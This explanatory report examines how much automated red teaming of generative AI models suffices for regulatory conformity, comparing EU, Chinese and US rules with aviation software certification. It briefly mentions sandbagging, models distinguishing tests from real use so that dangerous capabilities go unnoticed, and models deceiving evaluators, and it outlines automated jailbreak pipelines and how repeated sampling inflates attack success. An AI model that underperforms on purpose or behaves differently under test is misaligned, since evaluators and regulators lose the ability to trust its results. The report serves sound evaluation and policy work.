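# How much automated red teaming is enough for regulatory conformity

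## Red teaming, conformity and the meaning of adequate testing

Red teaming means searching a system for harmful or forbidden behaviour by acting as an attacker would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation later used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified computer systems.

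Generative AI models produce text, code or images on request. A red team tries to make a model produce something its developer has ruled out, such as instructions for a weapon or another person's private data. An attack that gets past the model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from a workshop of academics, officials and company staff that there are no best practices for this kind of testing.

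The looseness mattered less while red teaming was voluntary. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it a legal requirement. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, so someone has to decide whether a provider has tested enough.

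### How an automated run works

In automated red teaming, software generates the attacks and often scores the results as well. The software is usually another language model. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a system that has all the usual parts:

1. The testers list the harms they are looking for. Wei and colleagues chose six, among them data leaks, misuse of tools and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and gathered seed prompts from vulnerability databases and the research literature.
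2. An attack generator turns this material into attacks. For each harm it receives an instruction that describes the kind of attack wanted but leaves the wording open. It then varies the results by swapping words, rebuilding sentences, changing the surrounding context or sharpening the attack.
3. The software sends each attack to the target model, the one under test, and records the answer.
4. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for key phrases, or a model. Wei and colleagues combined word rules, comparison of meaning and signs in the model's behaviour into a score from 0 to 1 for each harm.
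5. The scores go back to the generator, which keeps the prompts that came closer to a failure or tried something new, drops the near-duplicates, and varies the survivors again.
6. When the run ends, the software compiles a report that ranks the findings by severity and records whether they recurred on repeated runs.

Some runs leave out the feedback. The generator fills in a fixed set of templates, and the software sends each prompt once.

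Wei and colleagues tested their system on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. With the same number of queries, it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, while human experts found 12, template attacks 18 and an earlier automated method 23. Although the team tested its own tool on only one model, the result is decent evidence that adaptive search finds more faults for the same effort. It does not show how many faults remained. The search stops when it has used its allotted prompts or when further rounds add little coverage, defined as the share of harm categories in which at least one attack has succeeded. Coverage is a sensible target for finding faults, but it is useless to a regulator looking at a clean result, in which the judge scored no attack as successful. On a model without faults, coverage would stay at zero however long and cleverly the software searched.

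### What the attack success rate counts

The headline number in the report is usually the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts scored as having produced the forbidden behaviour. If the judge flags 50 answers out of 1,000, the rate is 5 per cent, and a clean result is a rate of zero.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies calculate success rates by counting goals rather than attempts. If the goal is a guide to building a phishing website, the software tries many times, and a single success counts as success for the whole goal. In one published comparison the paper examines, the method that scored 89 per cent had 392 answers per goal to choose from, while its rival, which scored 31 per cent, had one. A prompt that works only once in a hundred tries has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once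 in 392 tries.

They also tested simply repeating the request. They took 160 prompts published by another team and put each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, 50 times at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a successful attack. The other team had reported 31 per cent with one answer per prompt. Some of the gap may come from the setting and from a slightly different judge, but most of it is surely due to the repetition. An attack success rate, even a rate of zero, therefore means little unless one knows how many times the testers tried each prompt.

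A deeper difficulty is that red teaming serves two purposes that need different evidence. One is to find faults. A single working jailbreak proves that the model can produce the forbidden output, however contrived the prompt, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". The other is to show that faults are rare, for example that only a few in a million prompts of a certain kind would succeed. To support such a claim, testers have to define the population of prompts and draw a representative sample from it. An attack generator that searches for weak spots does not produce a representative sample, so nobody can convert the 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B into a failure rate for its users.

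CSET accordingly advises treating red-team results as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions, never as an assurance of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, thinks many critics take this too far. In Kaur's view, a clean result does support some claims, and evaluators can calculate which ones from the number of independent trials and the failure rate that concerns them. Kaur adds that the test inputs must represent real use, and that good behaviour on them must carry over to prompts outside the test. Both positions imply that a report of "no successful attacks" is incomplete without a description of how the system was tested.

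### When is a test good enough?

Software engineers faced this problem half a century ago. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, a complete test would take more than 10,000 years. Any practical test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

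A language model has far more possible inputs to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10<sup>50</sup> different prompts of only ten pieces.

In the *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Dijkstra called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that bugs are absent. His remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and develop each program together with a proof of its correctness. Developers of generative models cannot currently follow this advice. Nobody has a proof that a large model will refuse what it should refuse, and the model consists of billions of learned numbers that no programmer arranged with a proof in mind. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on testing, and if complete testing is impossible, there must be a standard for deciding which incomplete tests are adequate.

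An adequacy criterion is a rule, set in advance, for deciding when a body of testing is sufficient for a given claim. Goodenough and Gerhart made the idea central to the study of testing in 1975 with *Toward a theory of test data selection*, which proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors if the criterion behind them is reliable and valid. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines both terms. A criterion is reliable if every test set that satisfies it gives the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies it would expose that error. Suppose a program passes one test set that satisfies a criterion with both properties. Because the criterion is reliable, the program would pass every other such set. Because the criterion is valid, at least one of those sets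 would have failed if the program contained an error, so it contains none.

A rule for red teaming might require testers to write 200 attack templates and fill in each one 25 ways. This rule is probably valid, since for almost any weakness somebody could write a template that exposes it. But it is not reliable, because an unimaginative team and an inventive one could both follow it exactly and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

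No computable criterion meets both conditions for ordinary software either. Zhu and colleagues describe how researchers soon recognised this, gave up on the ideal and looked for workable approximations. The simplest is statement coverage, under which testing is adequate once the tests have run every statement in the program. Another is mutation adequacy, in which testers plant artificial faults and count how many the tests catch. Formally, such a criterion is a function of the program, its specification and the set of tests. It returns either a yes or no, which makes it a stopping rule, or a degree between 0 and 1, which makes it a measurement. Setting a pass mark turns the measurement into a stopping rule.

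The three inputs do not include the test results, so a program can fail an adequate test or pass an inadequate one. Providers therefore cannot use "the judge flagged nothing" as an adequacy criterion, though they may be tempted to. The specification is also a problem. The multiplier's specification is arithmetic, but a generative model's would be an exact description of forbidden output, which Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies seldom supply.

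Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, proposed axioms that any acceptable adequacy criterion must satisfy and examined five existing criteria, only two of which satisfied them all. Several of the axioms seem almost obvious: every program must have some adequate test set, a criterion must not always demand exhaustive testing, adding tests to an adequate set must leave it adequate, and the empty set is never adequate. Others are less obvious and bear more directly on AI models. Two programs may be close in structure, or even in what they compute, and still need different tests. Testing each part of a program adequately also does not guarantee that the whole has been adequately tested, or vice versa.

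The criterion "run at least 5,000 prompts" satisfies all of the obvious axioms but fails the others, because it sets the same requirement for every model and every product built on one, whatever they contain. Critics of Weyuker, whom Zhu and colleagues cite, objected that the axioms do not distinguish between most serious criteria, and this seems fair. The axioms can rule out bad criteria but cannot identify the best one. They do rule out a bare count of prompts, which is what test reports tend to put forward.

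Zhu and colleagues note that in practice testing commonly stops when the money or time runs out. A company may use that stopping rule internally, but a legal procedure cannot, because two honest providers with different budgets would then have to meet different requirements.

### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For many goods, the manufacturer tests the product, keeps a technical file and signs a declaration. For riskier goods, the law often requires an outside body to examine the file, the product or the manufacturer's quality system, and to issue a certificate. In both cases, market authorities can ask for the evidence later.

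The law tends to state its requirements in general terms, such as that a product must be safe or robust, and to leave the detail to technical standards. Under European product law, a maker who follows a recognised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. This presumption is valuable, so the content of the standard matters a great deal. A standard for pressure vessels fixes how far the test pressure must exceed the working pressure and what counts as a pass. If it only required makers to "test the vessel under pressure", a mild test would earn the same legal benefit as a severe one, and buyers would learn almost nothing from the certificate.

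A duty to red-team a model, with no adequacy criterion attached, is in the position of that second standard.

### Five thousand clean prompts

Suppose a provider asks a regulator to accept its testing of a new model as sufficient. The provider's engineers wrote 200 attack templates, and software produced 25 variants of each, for a total of 5,000 attack prompts. The model answered each prompt once, and an automated judge flagged none of the answers. From this evidence, the provider concludes that the model resists misuse.

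The regulator has learned only that, on one occasion, this judge flagged none of the model's answers to these prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues would call this a descriptive claim. The provider's conclusion goes well beyond it, because it also covers prompts nobody sent and includes a judgement about whether the model is good enough. How much of that conclusion the regulator can accept depends on the answers to six questions, and a bad answer to one can undermine good answers to the rest. For example, if the judge cannot recognise a harmful answer in Swahili, another 50,000 prompts in Swahili will not help.

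- Coverage: do the 200 templates reach the different ways in which this model can fail, or do they circle round a few familiar tricks?
- Amount: how rare must failures be for 5,000 clean answers to be likely? Variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together, so Kaur would credit the provider with fewer than 5,000 independent trials, and perhaps far fewer.
- Realism: do the prompts resemble what attackers and ordinary users will send? Real attackers ask again and change tactics. Models, for their part, have become better at telling a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues give as a reason why dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.
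- Scoring: would the judge have flagged a harmful answer if the model had given one? A judge that never flags anything would have produced the same file.
- Reproducibility: would the same prompts come out clean next week, or in the regulator's own laboratory? Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that an attack success rate belongs to one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it.
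- Independence: who wrote the templates, who built the judge, and did the same people decide which run to submit? Kaur regards the conflict of interest here as something that no improvement in method can remove.

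## What current rules require of adversarial testing

European Union law does not fix how much adversarial testing the makers of the most capable models must do. A Chinese national standard sets both the number of test questions and the pass mark. California and New York mainly require developers to disclose their safety practices. For the provider with 5,000 clean prompts, China is the only one of these places where an official could check much of its compliance by counting.

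### Systems and models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is an application with a purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own systems.

Formal conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems, which include safety components in transport, tools that score exams, CV-sorting software and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Providers must complete the assessment before they sell such a system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no numerical threshold. Technical standards should eventually supply the detail.

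The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, partly because those standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Generative models come under these rules when a company builds them into a high-risk system. The Omnibus's list of technologies that outside assessment bodies can apply to assess includes generative AI systems based on general-purpose models. Such a body may one day have to judge red-team results for a language model inside a medical device. It may have less to judge on cybersecurity, because a system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap.

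One rule for AI systems already depends on whether safeguards are adequate. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Under the Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its legal provisions), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must allow for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards.

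A provider can hardly demonstrate this without red teaming. The recitals do not specify how large a reduction is enough, or how often an output must recur to be reproducible, so an output that appears once in a hundred tries may or may not count. The testing itself may also be legally risky, since the exemption for red teaming with child abuse material applies only where national law provides a defence for it.

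### What Article 55 requires

A general-purpose model on its own does not go through conformity assessment. Instead, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act sets duties for providers whose models pose systemic risk, meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. CSET (July 2025) gave the working threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations during training.

These providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

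The duty to document is useful because it gives a regulator something to examine. But the stated aim of the testing is to find faults, not to show that the remaining ones are rare. The article does not specify the number or kinds of attacks required, or the failure rate at which a provider may stop testing.

"State of the art" is the only phrase that rules out a token effort. It compares a provider's testing with the best in the field. That is demanding where good methods exist, but elsewhere even the most advanced test available may be too weak to support the claim based on it. The reference to standardised protocols is similarly weak, because the international standard for red teaming is still at an early stage.

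Article 55 gives providers three ways to show that they comply:

- They may follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. This gives them a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers.
- Until such a standard exists, they may rely on an approved code of practice.
- If they do neither, they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

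The article attaches a presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards, although CSET's analysis described the EU's code of practice as offering one. The code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that has signed the code can cite it to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find its testing insufficient.

### Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice

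The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks. Red teaming is one of several methods they may use, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal unexpected behaviour.

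Appendix 3 contains the detailed rules for the full assessment that signatories must complete before they put a model on the market. Signatories also run lighter tests during development, which need not follow the appendix. The Code gives automated evaluations as an example of these lighter tests, so an automated red-teaming run can serve as one without meeting any of the standards below, but it must meet them to count towards the full assessment.

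**Scientific quality.** Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code's glossary defines each term and suggests evidence for it:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting and free from flaws in method that could undermine them. Suggested evidence includes large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, and steps to keep test material out of the training data.
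- External validity means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider may show this by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from the real world.
- Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. An independent party might repeat the evaluation successfully, for instance, or the provider might give the AI Office enough material to check it. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

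These definitions cover much of what a regulator would want to know about the 5,000 prompts, but they do not establish whether 5,000 is enough, because "large enough" only restates the question. All the suggested evidence is also optional, since the glossary offers it as examples. The entry on external validity is particularly weak, because a provider could produce the suggested kind of evidence by documenting that its test looks nothing like a real attack, which would show that the test lacks external validity.

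**Elicitation** is the effort testers make to draw out the full range of what a model can or will do. Appendix 3.2 requires them to use at least state-of-the-art techniques, to minimize the risks that they miss a capability or that the model deceives them. Testers might give the model more computing time, connect it to tools, rework the prompts or train it further. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's risk scenarios. They must also match the conditions in which customers will use the model, such as the tools it will have.

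This comes closer to an adequacy criterion than anything else in the appendix, because it ties the strength of the test to the attacker's abilities. If the scenario involves a skilled team that can retrain the model, 5,000 prompts from fixed templates are not enough, even if they find no failures. But the provider writes the scenarios. The Code requires them to be "appropriate" in number and detail, and a provider that considers only unskilled attackers can satisfy the rule with a weak test.

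The Code specifies an attacker for theft of the model. Its glossary describes hostile outsiders roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no prior access to the target. Providers must include such outsiders when they define the threats that their security has to withstand. Appendix 3 has no comparable description of the person trying to jailbreak the model. Testers have to match misuse actors who are described only as "relevant". A fuller description would be easy to write and would give testers far more guidance.

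Appendix 3.3 of the Code covers the measures meant to keep a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. Evaluations must test these safeguards under adversarial pressure. The Code names jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, the latter meaning that an attacker retrains the model to undo its safety training. Providers have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already bypassed them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

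The required breadth and depth of this testing depend on how much the provider's case relies on the safeguards. Suppose one company argues that its model has too little information about pathogens to help anybody build a weapon. Another admits that its model has enough, and relies on refusals. The second company needs much more jailbreak testing, because its whole argument fails if the refusals fail. The principle is sensible, but the Code does not define levels of testing, so the companies know only that the second must do more than the first.

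Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A doctorate, three years of relevant work or having developed a widely used evaluation method can indicate this expertise. The teams must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. They also need engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

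The same part of the appendix contains its only figure for the amount of testing. Teams must have enough time to design, run and analyse their evaluations, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods. This is a reasonable protection against rushed work by human experts, but a poor measure of effort in automated red teaming, because software could send 5,000 prompts or 50 million in the same four weeks. Because the figure is an example, a provider can use a shorter period if it can defend that period as appropriate.

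Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. The provider does not need them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The glossary defines independence as freedom from financial, operational and managerial ties to the provider, but evaluators who depend on the provider for access may not be independent in practice.

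The appendix sets no pass mark, sample size or coverage figure. Under other parts of the Code, providers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, normally measurable levels of capability, and add a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. CSET sees some protection in requiring providers to fix these criteria in advance, since they cannot then loosen them when a launch is near. The requirement does prevent that abuse, but a company can still choose a lenient criterion at the start, and a measurable level of capability does not specify how hard testers must try before concluding that the model has not reached it.

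The provider reports all this to the AI Office. Its report must describe how each evaluation worked, how the testers scored it and what elicitation they used. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few for checking a large automated run. If 50 of the 5,000 answers were harmful and the judge had missed every one, five random samples would include a harmful answer only about 5 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when a provider reports no harmful answers.

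For adversarial testing, the Code leaves providers to decide most of what counts as a sufficient result, and why. Some openness is reasonable, because the Code's recitals describe finding the most effective safety methods as an evolving challenge, and a required number of prompts set in July 2025 could soon have become too easy to meet. But a rule that is updated as the state of the art changes can still require providers to state and justify, before testing, what result would be sufficient.

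### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to models. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine.

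The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, takes the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have their documentation ready and to have signed the Code or be complying in another way. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

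The AI Office may develop an answer to how much testing is enough as it examines replies to a request for information, but the request itself does not settle the question. Without a published criterion, the Office has to judge each file individually. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. A team of that size can examine a few important models closely but cannot repeat every provider's tests, so the Office will depend heavily on the quality of the providers' own evidence.

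### China's numerical rule

China has chosen a rule that officials can check with simple arithmetic. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is aimed mainly at public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the official process for filing and registering them.

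The main text requires that at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output be free of 31 listed risks. An appendix describes how to test this. It also describes two tests of refusal, one with questions that the model should decline and one with questions that it should answer. Its figures are as follows:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 for manual checks and 1,000 for checks by software | At least 90 per cent of answers free of the listed risks, in both checks |
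| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 20 for each of 17 risks | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with at least 20 for each type of question | 300 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

The banks must cover every language and every type of output that the service offers, and testers must update them at least once a month. The provider must reassess the model after any important change to it. The appendix is "for reference", so the 90 per cent floor is more binding than the method for measuring it. CSET, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

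The size of the bank and the minimum for each risk form an adequacy criterion, because testers can check them before the model answers any questions. The pass marks then determine whether the results are good enough. The provider with 5,000 clean prompts would easily clear the 90 per cent mark, but its testing would fall short of the reference method if the prompts missed any of the 31 risks or if no person had checked a sample of the answers. The two refusal tests are also well designed, since a model cannot pass both by refusing everything.

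A provider can still meet all these figures without testing its model against a determined attacker. Testers draw questions from a prepared bank and do not have to adapt them when the model refuses. The standard also suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but its instructions for building the banks do not require providers to keep those questions out of the later test. The European Code, by contrast, recommends keeping test material out of training.

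The list of risks also differs from the European one. It begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, then covers discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. None of the 31 entries mentions help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, although a general entry for illegal content might include them. The 90 per cent floor gives every risk the same weight, so a service can give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 questions and pass, whether those answers contain insults or something much worse. A single pass mark is unlikely to suit such different harms, although the Chinese rule does state explicitly what failure rate it accepts.

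### Disclosure laws in California and New York

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but two states have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and amended on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul objected to the first version because it would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this by bringing the law closer to California's, but did not add a testing criterion like China's. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the resulting duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed documents on risk management and reporting safety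 incidents. The heaviest obligations fall on large developers, which must publish a framework for managing risk and follow it.

In both New York and California, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives New York's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

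A duty to follow its own published framework can constrain a company. If it promises 50,000 attack attempts before each release and carries out 5,000, it would breach that duty. But the company decides what to promise, and a modest plan is easier to comply with. Public criticism may push companies to promise more if outsiders can tell a strong test from a weak one. New York could in principle go further, since the amended act gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules.

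### International standards in preparation

Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the obvious place to look for them. ISO and its sister body, the IEC, are writing a series of documents on testing AI. ISO (2025) published Part 2, an overview of how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI systems, in November 2025. The parts on red teaming are not finished.

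Part 7, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, will cover red teaming. ISO registered the project on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, when a new project enters a committee's work programme. The German standards body DIN also lists it as an approved work item on its *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* page. The planned document will give guidance on choosing risks and types of attack, planning and running tests, and reporting the results. Its published scope does not mention a threshold for sufficient testing.

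Part 8, ISO/IEC 42119-8, concerns generative systems that take text prompts and return text. ISO lists it at the same stage and notes that a working group has prepared a draft. The draft covers red teaming as one way to assess quality, including safety, and will contain both requirements and guidance. Singapore proposed the standard. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that the responsible committee considered it at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026. Its supporters hope to make results easier to reproduce and to compare between organisations and countries. That would help a regulator faced with two incompatible test reports, even if the standard never set a pass mark.

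Publication is likely to take some time, since ISO standards usually go through several years of review and voting. Neither document would by itself give a provider the presumption of conformity under Article 55. A European standards body would have to adopt the document's content in a standard that the Commission had requested.

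## How aircraft and car certification decide that verification is enough

The amount of verification required for airliner software depends on how bad a failure would be, and the manufacturer knows that amount before anyone writes a test. Carmakers work in a similar way. But both systems rely on assumptions about the product, most of which don't hold for generative models.

### Software levels in aviation

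The manufacturer of a new aircraft has to work out what could go wrong with each function, such as the autopilot or fuel management. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that wrong or unintended behaviour is often more serious than a complete loss of the function. Engineers place each failure in one of five categories. The worst is catastrophic, meaning the aircraft could not continue to fly and land safely, and the mildest has no effect on safety. They may then change the design, for instance by adding a backup, so that fewer failures are severe.

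Each piece of software gets a level from A to E, set by the worst failure it could lead to. DO-178C is the guideline for airborne software that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognise. It attaches a list of objectives to each level, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives these counts:

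| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Independence means that someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Other commonly quoted counts for the independence column are three lower at every level from A to D, but the pattern is the same. The number of objectives more than doubles from level D to level C. From B to A it grows by only two, but 12 more objectives need an independent check. Much of the extra rigour at level A therefore comes from independent checking.

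Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for its software level. The list of objectives therefore serves as the criterion for adequate verification. It exists before testing starts and does not depend on the applicant's budget.

A manufacturer may propose a different method if it can show that the method serves the same purpose. Rushby points out that this is difficult because DO-178 does not state the purpose of most of its objectives. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructed for the FAA the argument behind the objectives. Anyone who adapts them for AI will need that argument too, since an objective that makes sense for a flight computer may have no purpose in a language model.

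### One requirement, from hazard to test

Rushby gives the example of a fire in the cargo hold. The manufacturer can reduce this hazard with an automatic system that detects and puts out fires, but the system brings hazards of its own. It might miss a fire, or release its gas when there is none. If the analysis rates a missed fire as catastrophic, the detection software is level A. A simplified chain from hazard to test, with invented figures, might look like this:

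1. The system requirement is that the crew must receive a warning within 60 seconds of a fire starting.
2. The high-level software requirement is that the alarm must go on once at least two of the three smoke detectors have reported smoke for five seconds.
3. The low-level requirement describes a counter. It rises by one for every tenth of a second in which two detectors report smoke, and otherwise returns to zero. The alarm goes on at 50.
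4. A programmer writes the few lines of code that do this.
5. Engineers write tests from the requirements. Smoke at two detectors for five seconds must set off the alarm, while 4.9 seconds, or smoke at one detector, must not. They then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, using the demanding MC/DC measure at level A.

Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that every requirement has to lead to code and a test, and every piece of code has to lead back to a requirement. Code with no matching requirement counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly. For example, a programmer might have left in a routine that silences the alarm during maintenance. The tests above could all pass without running it, but an engineer trying to trace it to a requirement would find none.

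Dijkstra's objection still applies, because these tests cannot prove the software has no bugs. But unlike a red team testing a language model, the engineers have a finite list of intended behaviours to check and a way to find code that does something else.

### The one-in-a-billion target

Aviation's best-known safety figure is 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight-hour, or one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion hours. The regulation only requires such failures to be "extremely improbable". The number comes from official guidance, where it is an aid to engineering judgement. Rushby gives two explanations for it.

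There are two explanations for the target that each potentially catastrophic failure be rarer than once in 10<sup>9</sup> flight hours. One starts with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10<sup>7</sup> hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece, or 100 in all. If none of the 100 is to happen in the life of the fleet, each must be rarer than once in 10<sup>9</sup> hours. The other explanation starts with the record of an older generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour. Dividing that rate among the same 100 failures again gives 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. The targets for the next two categories, hazardous and major, are 10<sup>-7</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour.

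The target applies to a failure of the aircraft's systems, such as the loss of all fire warnings. Engineers can calculate how likely such a failure is from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent detectors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation does not work for software, because software does not wear out and two copies of the same program will fail together when they receive the same troublesome input.

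Nobody can measure such a rate by testing either, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Instead, engineers break the aircraft's design down until they reach the software, write requirements for it, and demand that the code meet them. Tables of software levels, including Rapita's, often list a failure rate beside each level, but engineers don't measure the software against that rate.

### Why regulators accept process in place of measurement

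Rushby calls the result a conundrum. The target is a failure rate, but the evidence concerns correctness, and it is not obvious why more reviews and tests should make failures 100 times rarer.

The answer that Rushby favours comes from work by Bertolino and Strigini and by Littlewood. They consider the possibility that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. No reviewer can be sure of this, but a reviewer can reasonably think it more likely for level A software than for level B. Since perfect software never fails, the chance of failure is:

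P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

If there is one chance in 1,000 that the software is imperfect, and imperfect software would fail once in a million hours, multiplying the two gives a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. Both numbers are hard to justify, and DO-178C does not require anyone to estimate them. Still, the formula explains how careful development could support a far stronger claim than testing could. But it only helps if there is a real chance that the software has no dangerous faults, and that chance is close to zero for today's generative models, which skilled attackers regularly jailbreak.

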